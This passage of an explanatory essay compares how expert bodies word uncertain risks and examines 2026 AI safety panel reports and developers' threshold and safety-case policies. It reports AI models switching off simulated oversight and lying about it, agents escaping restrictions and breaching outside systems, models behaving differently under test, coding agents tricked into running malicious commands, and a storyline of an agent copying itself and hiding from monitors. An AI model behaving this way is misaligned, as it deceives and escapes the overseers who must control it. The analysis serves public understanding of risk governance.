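The sample is biased towards reassurances that proved wrong, which may be why these cases seem to favour candour. BSE is famous because the reassurance failed. If the disease had stayed in cattle, few people would now know Southwood's name or remember the photograph of Gummer with a beefburger. Governments have let people eat sheep from flocks with scrapie for generations without needing an inquiry. CERN told the public that its collider posed no danger, which went further than its own calculations, and it has suffered no visible loss of trust.

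Warnings can also reduce trust. In 1976 American officials feared that a flu outbreak at an army base would become a pandemic like the one in 1918. They vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Opponents of vaccination have cited the campaign ever since.

The asteroid was an easy test of candour because astronomers had a reliable theory, new measurements arrived every few days, and the answer was welcome. If the probability had climbed to 40%, publishing it would have been just as right, but the public might have reacted very differently. By contrast, Southwood's group could not reduce its uncertainty within weeks, and the 2021 mission depended on a government that controlled the evidence.

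If trust is all that counts, a rough calculation suggests when a caveat is worth adding. Suppose that an expert body that has to reverse a reassurance loses half a standard deviation less trust if it admitted the possibility at the start. That figure is a guess, since nobody has measured it outside short experiments. Adding a range lowers trust in the source by about 0.03 standard deviations, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a reversal is above 0.03/0.5, or 6%. A vague sentence lowers trust by 0.21 and is worthwhile only above 42%. By this calculation, CERN had little to gain from a caveat because it was very unlikely to have to reverse itself, while Southwood's group would have done best to quantify its uncertainty.

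Candour is useful for more than building trust. The slaughterhouse workers needed to know why spinal cord mattered, whether or not knowing made them think better of the Ministry of Agriculture.

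## How scientific panels word the risks of AI

Scientists who assess AI for governments have much the same problem as Southwood's group had with BSE in 1989. They have to describe a harm that might be extremely serious without knowing how likely it is. Two expert bodies published three documents on this in 2026, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired or co-chaired both bodies.

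Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries nominated advisers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July and a brief on loss of control in September. The UN General Assembly created this 40-member panel in 2025, and Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Neither group makes policy recommendations.

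### "Experts disagree"

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that "experts disagree about the likelihood" of this. Some experts think it could end in human extinction. Others find catastrophe implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

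Readers cannot tell from this wording how far apart the experts are. Bengio and colleagues report that the worried experts consider loss of control "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it would be so severe. An expert could say that whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 50%. A sceptic who calls it "implausible" might mean one in a million or 1%, and 1% is ten times the estimate of a worried expert who puts the chance at 0.1%.

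The contributors would have struggled to agree on a figure. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, had argued that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, has warned publicly about extinction.

Bengio and colleagues did explain what experts disagree about, which is more useful than only reporting that they disagree. Loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human oversight, tend to do so, and work in a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computers. Experts disagree about how each of these will develop. On abilities, the report found that AI agents failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In laboratory tests, however, some models had switched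 off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues concluded that "current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", which is the closest any of the three documents comes to plain reassurance.

The report also warns that including a risk does not mean it is likely or severe. Jurors who heard that a gun "cannot be excluded" assumed the examiner had a reason to mention it. The caveat guards against the same inference, but it appears on page 44 and not in the executive summary.

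Summaries do seem to preserve a statement that experts disagree. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers, kept the point that views on the likelihood vary widely. Reporting a disagreement may slightly reduce a panel's credibility, as the trust experiments found, but in this case experts do disagree.

### "No scientific guarantees"

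The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in its preliminary report that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions." An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. The panel also reported growing evidence that agents already violate instructions.

If agents already do this, readers would learn more from how often it happens and under what conditions than from being told there is no guarantee against it. For a related problem, the panel reports that attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

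For harms that have not happened, the phrase has the same fault as "cannot be ruled out", since it is true whether the chance is one in a billion or one in two. The panel also wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without indicating how likely those outcomes are.

It gave more detail about the economy. It reported a median expert forecast of 1.2% annual productivity growth in America by 2030, or about 2% if AI progress is rapid, and noted that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten. It could have reported the spread of opinion on catastrophe in the same way, since several surveys have collected expert estimates.

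The panel also gives examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list includes jobs, productivity and the use of AI to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. A reader could easily infer that the panel is surer about loss of control than about AI's effect on jobs, which the members probably did not mean.

### Too early or too late

Both bodies describe an "evidence dilemma". In the February version, governments that act too early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The UN panel's executive summary emphasises the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists it might be too late to decide. UNRIC's *AI explained*, a plain-language version by the UN's information centre for Western Europe, says that the technology "may already have moved on" by then. This is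 a milder worry because an outdated rule, unlike a catastrophe, can be corrected.

Whether to wait depends on two probabilities, and neither body estimates them. Suppose a precaution costs £3 billion and would prevent a loss of £100 billion that has a 5% chance of happening. A government that acts now pays £3 billion. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger turns out not to exist. If the danger is real, it can still pay the £3 billion, unless the evidence comes too late, in which case it loses £100 billion. If d is the chance that the evidence comes too late, the expected cost of waiting, in billions, is

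0.05 × [3 × (1 − d) + 100 × d]

This is more than £3 billion only if d is above 59%. If the chance of the loss were 20% instead of 5%, acting now would be better whenever d was above 12%. So officials who hear only that the evidence may come too late know they face a hard choice, but not which option is better.

### The September brief

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* is a brief about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped their restrictions and broke into outside systems. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control, but said in its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), that this uncertainty should not count as "evidence that these systems will stay controllable".

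This is the most careful wording in the three documents. It guards against readers taking a warning as a forecast or the lack of a forecast as reassurance. The panel reasoned the same way about the incident itself, writing that people's success in stopping these agents does not show that they will be able to stop more capable ones. But the wording sets no upper or lower limit on the probability, so readers cannot use it to compare this danger with others.

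Other parts of the press release are less restrained. The headline says that key risk factors "came together", and Bengio is quoted as saying that researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control and that all three were now present in a real system. The February report has essentially the same conditions, but there they had to be strong enough to make regaining control extremely costly or impossible. In the summer incident, people did stop the agents. A reader who treats the three conditions as a checklist may conclude that loss of control has already happened.

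The panel had also made its definition of loss of control much broader since February. In the September brief, the term means that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The summer incident arguably meets that definition, which is presumably why the panel wrote "severe" when it declined to make a prediction. A minister who compares February's reassurance with September's warning cannot easily tell how much of the difference comes from new evidence and how much from the new definition. Readers had the same trouble with the European food panel's verdicts on E171.

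### No common scale

Neither body sets out a scale like the IPCC's. Both use "likely", "plausible" and "may" in their everyday senses. Bengio and colleagues, for example, call four paths for AI up to 2030 "plausible", ranging from a standstill to systems that match or surpass people at mental work, but do not say which they think is most probable.

The panels do give numbers for some forecasts. In a pilot study on whether AI progress in the next few years could compress six years of advances into two, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The panels also reported an expert forecast that AI had an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By July 2026 the UN panel was reporting a top score of 88% on the test's first three tiers. Readers could see within months that the forecast had been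 far too cautious, which they could not have seen if the panels had only called such a score "plausible".

The UN panel had little time to devise a scale. Its members took office in February and wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, Ressa said at the launch press conference, according to an automatic UN transcript. The IPCC took some 20 years to agree on a common approach. Bengio said at the same press conference that the panel keeps science apart from policy partly because of the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Those disputes are also a reason to adopt a scale, since IPCC authors could answer delegates by pointing to a published definition. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

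### One sentence in the press

In the press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio said that, with growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour, science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase, either on its own or because of malicious users. This is the best-known sentence from the July launch, but it is not in the preliminary report.

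Ressa told reporters something slightly different on the same day, and journalists gave their own versions. The Kurdish news network Rudaw covered the launch, as did *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026), an article for the technology site eWeek.

| Source | What nobody can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Preliminary report | That AI agents will not violate instructions |
| Ressa at the launch | That the most advanced systems will do what people tell them |
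| Bengio in the press release | That AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase |
| Rudaw | That AI will remain under human control |
| Shein | That AI will not cause catastrophic harm |

These are very different claims. An agent that deletes a file it was told to keep has violated an instruction, but its owner can still switch it off, and the result is not a catastrophe. Rudaw went on to quote the panel's original sentence, so careful readers could see the difference.

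Shein called the lack of a guarantee the report's "startling conclusion", which gave one co-chair's sentence the authority of 40 scientists. Ressa had described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it contained only what members from very different backgrounds could agree on. Bengio's sentence did not need their agreement. Shein's opening also left out the condition that capabilities go on increasing, the evidence of deception, and the distinction between AI acting alone and people misusing it. All three appear further down the article, where she attributes the statement to Bengio. The headline went further and replaced the missing guarantee with a warning that AI "could" cause catastrophic harm. Teigen and Filkuková's experiments suggest that many readers will take this "could" to mean the harm is probable.

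Other headlines reported that scientists "can't rule out" catastrophic harm. This is logically close to what Bengio said, because anyone who could guarantee that a harm will not happen could also rule it out, but the emphasis is different. "Cannot guarantee" draws attention to an assurance that somebody ought to have given, whereas "can't rule out" suggests that scientists examined a particular danger and found something suspicious.

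Bengio had some evidence, but it supports only half of his sentence. Deceptive behaviour by AI systems is a reason to worry about what they might do on their own. It is weak evidence of the danger from malicious users, who could do great harm with an honest and obedient system. The panel itself wrote that the extent to which AI could help someone cause a pandemic was "poorly understood".

The press could report this without distorting it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) printed Bengio's sentence in full under that plain headline. A wire story by Le Poidevin avoided guarantees and listed the "risk of losing control" among several safety concerns. But panels know that most readers see only the headline, and a sentence without a probability leaves the headline writer to suggest one.

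### Tone, and the 2023 statement

Members of the panel have also objected to how other people talk about AI risk. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in New Vision, describes their answers to a reporter on 21 September 2026, the day the brief came out. The reporter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said that people had for too long treated the risk as either existential or unimportant, when the truth was more nuanced.

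Neither said the risk was small. Barral works for a company that builds the technology, so some readers will discount her answer. Ressa herself had warned in the July press release that the risks "to our species" were too high, which shows how hard it is to keep a moderate tone in a press release with room for only a few sentences.

Bengio drew a more useful distinction between what scientists know about AI risks and what they have only "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence. Experts still disagree about the extrapolations. In July, Bengio himself had combined the two in one sentence. Scientists have observed AI systems behaving deceptively, but catastrophic harm from more capable systems is an extrapolation. A reader who sees both in one sentence may think the evidence for the first also supports the second.

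In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that cited no evidence. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement gives no probability and no mechanism, which helped it attract hundreds of signatures. People could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, and whether they feared AI escaping control or terrorists using it to design a virus. But the same omissions mean that no discovery could show the statement to be wrong, and officials cannot learn from it which precautions would help. It was an appeal, not an assessment, so naming a priority was enough. The UN panel is not allowed to name priorities, but it can supply the probability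 or the mechanism that the statement left out.

### The same sentence, five ways

Each of the five views on what an expert body should say would change Bengio's sentence differently. The versions below are illustrations, not findings.

A panel that followed the collider physicists would look for something it could exclude. It might write, "Today's AI systems cannot escape human control, because they fail at steps that any escape would require." Bengio and colleagues made roughly this claim in February. The claim does not cover future systems, and even for current ones the support is weaker than in physics. No well-tested theory predicts how a system will behave from the way its developers trained it. The observations come largely from tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests and can behave differently in them, a problem physicists did not have with cosmic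 rays. The claim would also need an expiry date. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase in a year.

People who want a probability would prefer something like "Our members put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at between 0.1% and 20%, with a median of 3%." To write that, the panel would first have to define "catastrophic harm", choose a date and question its members formally, as Bamber and colleagues questioned ice specialists. But it would have no equivalent of the test questions that Bamber's team used.

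It could still make progress by splitting the question. The February report has forecasts of 20% and 8% for a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if that happens and 0.5% if it does not. The total is then

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 2.4%

with the experts' forecast and about 1.3% with the superforecasters'. On these assumptions the dispute about speed changes the answer by less than a factor of two, so the panel would do better to spend its time on the 10% and the 0.5%, which are invented here because nobody on the panel has published them.

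With a fixed scale, the panel would have to split the sentence, because the evidence for its parts differs so much: "AI agents sometimes violate instructions (robust evidence, high agreement). More capable agents will do so in ways that people cannot stop (limited evidence, low agreement)." Under the IPCC's rules, the second finding would get no likelihood rating. This version would make explicit Bengio's distinction between what is known and what is extrapolated, and it is the easiest of the five to produce. The panel would only need to publish a scale and have its members vote on the ratings, which might differ from those shown here.

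A storyline would describe how the harm might come about: "An agent with access to a cloud provider's systems copies itself to other computers, hides this from its monitors and continues to pursue a goal that its developers never intended. Nobody has estimated how likely this is." The panels already have most of the material for this part, but they lack the rest of the story, in which the escaped agent causes a catastrophe, and the early signs by which a government could recognise that it had begun. Bengio and colleagues list a lack of detailed threat modelling, which means working out such sequences step by step, among the main gaps in the evidence.

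Those who care most about the burden of proof would say that "cannot guarantee" implies that somebody should provide assurance, but not who, to what standard, or what happens in the meantime. They might write: "Developers must show an independent regulator that their most capable systems will stay under control before they release them, and none has yet done so." A guarantee would be the wrong standard, since no drug company could offer one either. The UN panel compares AI unfavourably with the pharmaceutical and aviation industries, where outsiders assess safety, but its mandate does not allow it to prescribe such a rule. It could, however, report which rules are in force and whether the evidence satisfies them. In its July report, the panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded certain risk thresholds, but that they set these thresholds themselves and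 no outsider verified them.

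## How AI developers use "cannot rule out" to decide on safeguards

The UN panel wrote that there were no scientific guarantees about AI agents, but it did not say what anyone should do about that. Some AI developers have a rule for acting on the same kind of doubt. If they cannot show that a new model lacks a dangerous ability, they apply the safeguards they would use if it had that ability.

The practice depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will need stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set one that a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls the matching safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They include filters that block dangerous requests and answers,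 and security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, relied on tests that the company fixed in advance. It dropped them in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. To release a model under weaker safeguards, its staff now had to make an "affirmative case" that the model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained in 2025 that the stronger safeguards therefore applied to any model that had reached a threshold and to any model that the company had not yet found to be well below it.

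### Tests for absence and tests for presence

Companies cannot test whether a chatbot helps novices make a biological weapon by letting them make one, so they use substitutes, such as written questions, simulated tasks and trials in which novices plan the work on paper. Some of these can show that a dangerous ability is absent and others that it is present, but few can do both.

To show absence, a company needs a test so easy that any dangerous model would pass it. Suppose that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that a dangerous model passes a quiz 99% of the time, and that a harmless one passes half the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to

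(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.2%

which is close to ruling the ability out. If it passes, the chance rises only to 18%, because many harmless models pass too.

To show that a model is dangerous, the company needs a test that harmless models almost never pass. Suppose harmless models pass a harder trial 1% of the time and dangerous models pass it half the time. A model that passes both the quiz and the trial is about 92% likely to be dangerous. One that passes the quiz but fails the trial still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the same as before either test. These figures are invented, but real models do end up in this position. They pass the easy tests, so those tests can no longer show that they are harmless, and their results on the hard tests are inconclusive, so "we cannot rule it out" accurately describes the results.

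Failing a test for a dangerous ability clears a model only if the testers got its best performance. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists the intention not to underestimate a model's abilities as a feature that developers' policies share. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

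### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025 under its ordinary safeguards because it judged the model to be well below the weapons threshold. But the model had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to have the stronger safeguards ready for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company adopted the protections because Opus 4 had done clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on important tests, so it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". The company did not claim that the model had reached the threshold or probably had. It was still testing the model, and said that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold.

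Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it found its behaviour more worrying, and some outside testers told the company it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also ran trials comparing novices using Opus 4 with novices using a search engine or older models, and biosecurity experts graded the results. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said the novices with Opus 4 did significantly better.

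Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same release, improved only modestly and kept the ordinary safeguards. So the tests distinguished between two new models, which is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic would have raised concerns about any model it released. Anthropic also stated that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, so it was still willing to rule out some possibilities.

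Anthropic presented the decision as more cautious than its policy required, since the policy let it use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But by Anthropic's own account, the policy required the stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it had not determined that. On a plain reading, the policy therefore already required the stronger safeguards.

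The precaution's burden was small compared with the possible loss, so the C/L rule justified it even at a low probability. The filters added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. At first they covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic could withdraw them if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

Journalists made the claim stronger. Perrigo's TIME exclusive, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, opened with Kaplan's view that the newest AI models might be able to help would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* said under its headline that the company had released "a model it classified as risky". Both articles explained further down that Anthropic was unsure. Kaplan told Perrigo, "We're not claiming affirmatively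 we know for sure this model is risky", but he also said that the company's modelling suggested that somebody might be able to synthesise something like COVID, and a reporter was likely to lead with that.

### A threshold that became hard to exclude

Anthropic had another threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, the policy required Anthropic to set out the main risks from models pursuing their own goals and to explain how the company had reduced them.

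On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public policy log that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, and adopted them. With Opus 4.6, it said it was getting harder to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but still ruled it out. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to do for later models. That report covered much the same danger as the document the threshold would have required, so Anthropic supplied part of the safeguard without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

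Two weeks later, on 24 February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect and replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so difficulty with one model cannot be the whole explanation. Even so, outsiders saw Anthropic drop the old threshold just as it was struggling to say that its models fell below it.

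The new threshold has also been hard to define. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), counts the threshold as crossed if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In the policy's example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The July revision added that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, no matter how much slower research would be without them.

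### From a promise to a report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when Opus 4 came out, described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this wording, which Version 3.0 dropped, as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. MarketNews, which reposted the February announcement, summarised other reasons: the thresholds had turned out to be more blurred than Anthropic expected, regulation was slow, and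 one company could hardly meet the highest safety levels alone.

Demanding safeguards can also discourage a company from admitting that it cannot rule out a danger. It loses little by admitting this if the required safeguard is cheap, but it could lose its place in the market if it must halt development or build security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, report that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, which could mislead others about the risk.

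Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old promise. Each report has to describe the danger that remains after the company's safeguards, acknowledge models that Anthropic thinks pose significant risks, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. The weapons safeguards from May 2025, which the company had said it might withdraw, are now a standing commitment.

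So when the doubt concerns weapons within reach of novices, Anthropic still applies a fixed set of protections. When it concerns automated research, Anthropic publishes an argument and plans to complete security and monitoring projects. The current policy also recommends that the argument be stronger when there is more doubt. While sabotage by an AI system is "merely plausible", a developer may rely on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need to restrict what models can do inside the company, monitor them, and show evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. This approach suits a gradual increase in risk better than a single threshold does, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has broken the rule.

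Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. They think that a company without the pause commitment is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments in a way that a report is not. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. But the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not taking equivalent measures, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a commitment that it won't keep.

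That is a fair defence of the new policy, but it counts against the old one. A commitment to stop if a risk cannot be excluded is useful only if the company will keep it, and outsiders could not check this in advance. Obsolete made a similar complaint in May 2025. Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but the policy's changelog shows that it dropped this commitment at the end of March 2025, less than two months before it released Opus 4.

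### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

In July 2025 OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice do severe biological harm. Anthropic had given essentially the same reasoning two months earlier. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice, that the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, while also working on defences against cyberattacks. Planning this way avoids an argument over each model but leads to some unnecessary safeguards.

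OpenAI changed its wording about a model called Astra as evidence came in. In August 2026 the company said Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* stated that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that no earlier model had triggered these safeguards and that the company expected them to sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

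A reader could learn more from these two statements than from the single one about Opus 4, because the second showed which way the doubt had been resolved. Such doubts are also easier to resolve for cyberattacks, since a company can let a model attack test systems and see whether it gets in, but cannot let a novice make a pathogen.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its framework also includes "early warning" tests with an alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before it reaches a critical level. The company must then work out how close the model is to that level and plan a response, which is a milder consequence than Anthropic attached to doubt about Opus 4. But the alert threshold gives the intermediate state a name, and "the model has reached the alert threshold but may not have reached the critical level" is less likely to mislead people than "we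 cannot rule it out".

### Safety cases

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI began to move from testing for dangerous abilities towards safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft makers and operators of nuclear power stations have long used them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is difficult to foresee.

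OpenAI followed this on 18 November with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review each time before it moves to the next stage, and the company may halt training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. OpenAI also conceded that it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends on isolating and monitoring the model.

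A safety case for a training run might claim that the model will do no serious harm outside the company because it cannot get out of its isolated computers, and because monitors would catch it if it did. The company has to support both claims. Suppose isolation fails in one run in 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If these failures are independent, a model gets out unnoticed in one run in 2,000. But a model clever enough to defeat the isolation may also be better at fooling the monitors. If the monitors missed every escape, the chance would be one in 100. Ron Fouchier's critics made the same objection when he multiplied together the effects of the safeguards in his flu laboratory.

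Unlike a "cannot rule out" threshold, a safety case lays out the argument in steps that others can challenge. Under a threshold rule, a company asks whether a model might be dangerous, and a poor test can make a dangerous model look safe. A safety case requires the company to explain why it is safe to proceed, so missing evidence counts against the company. That benefit depends on a reviewer who is willing to reject a weak case.

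### The developer as judge

Deciding in advance what doubt will lead to is an improvement on the usual practice of expert bodies. The European food panel's phrase about E171 also had a consequence, but under a law that the panel did not write. An AI developer writes the rule, designs the tests, and interprets the results. If it cannot rule out the risk, it must pay for safeguards or lose sales, while most of the harm from a false reassurance would fall on other people.

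At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a trust must also approve the report if the company's case depends heavily on comparisons with its rivals. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. This doesn't prove that any decision was wrong, and Anthropic did add costly safeguards to Opus 4 when it could have argued they were unnecessary. But a company can also change the standard it has to meet. About a week before that release, Anthropic narrowed its security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders in general, where it had previously excluded only the most dangerous kind. It reasoned that people were more likely to get help with weapons by bypassing the filters than through theft by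 an employee. That may well be right, but no one outside the company had to agree to the change.

Some outsiders now have better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. Williams and Freund's complaint that the company is largely "grading its own homework" therefore still applies to most of its reports.

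Admitting doubt can also create legal risk. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cited company leaders' own warnings as evidence. A lawyer might therefore advise a company to write "we found no evidence" in future, which would tell the public less than admitting doubt.

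Both companies want outsiders to judge whether AI systems are safe. OpenAI called in September 2026 for mandatory national safety rules tied to what models can do, and backed a California bill on independent safety assessments. Anthropic said in its July policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough.
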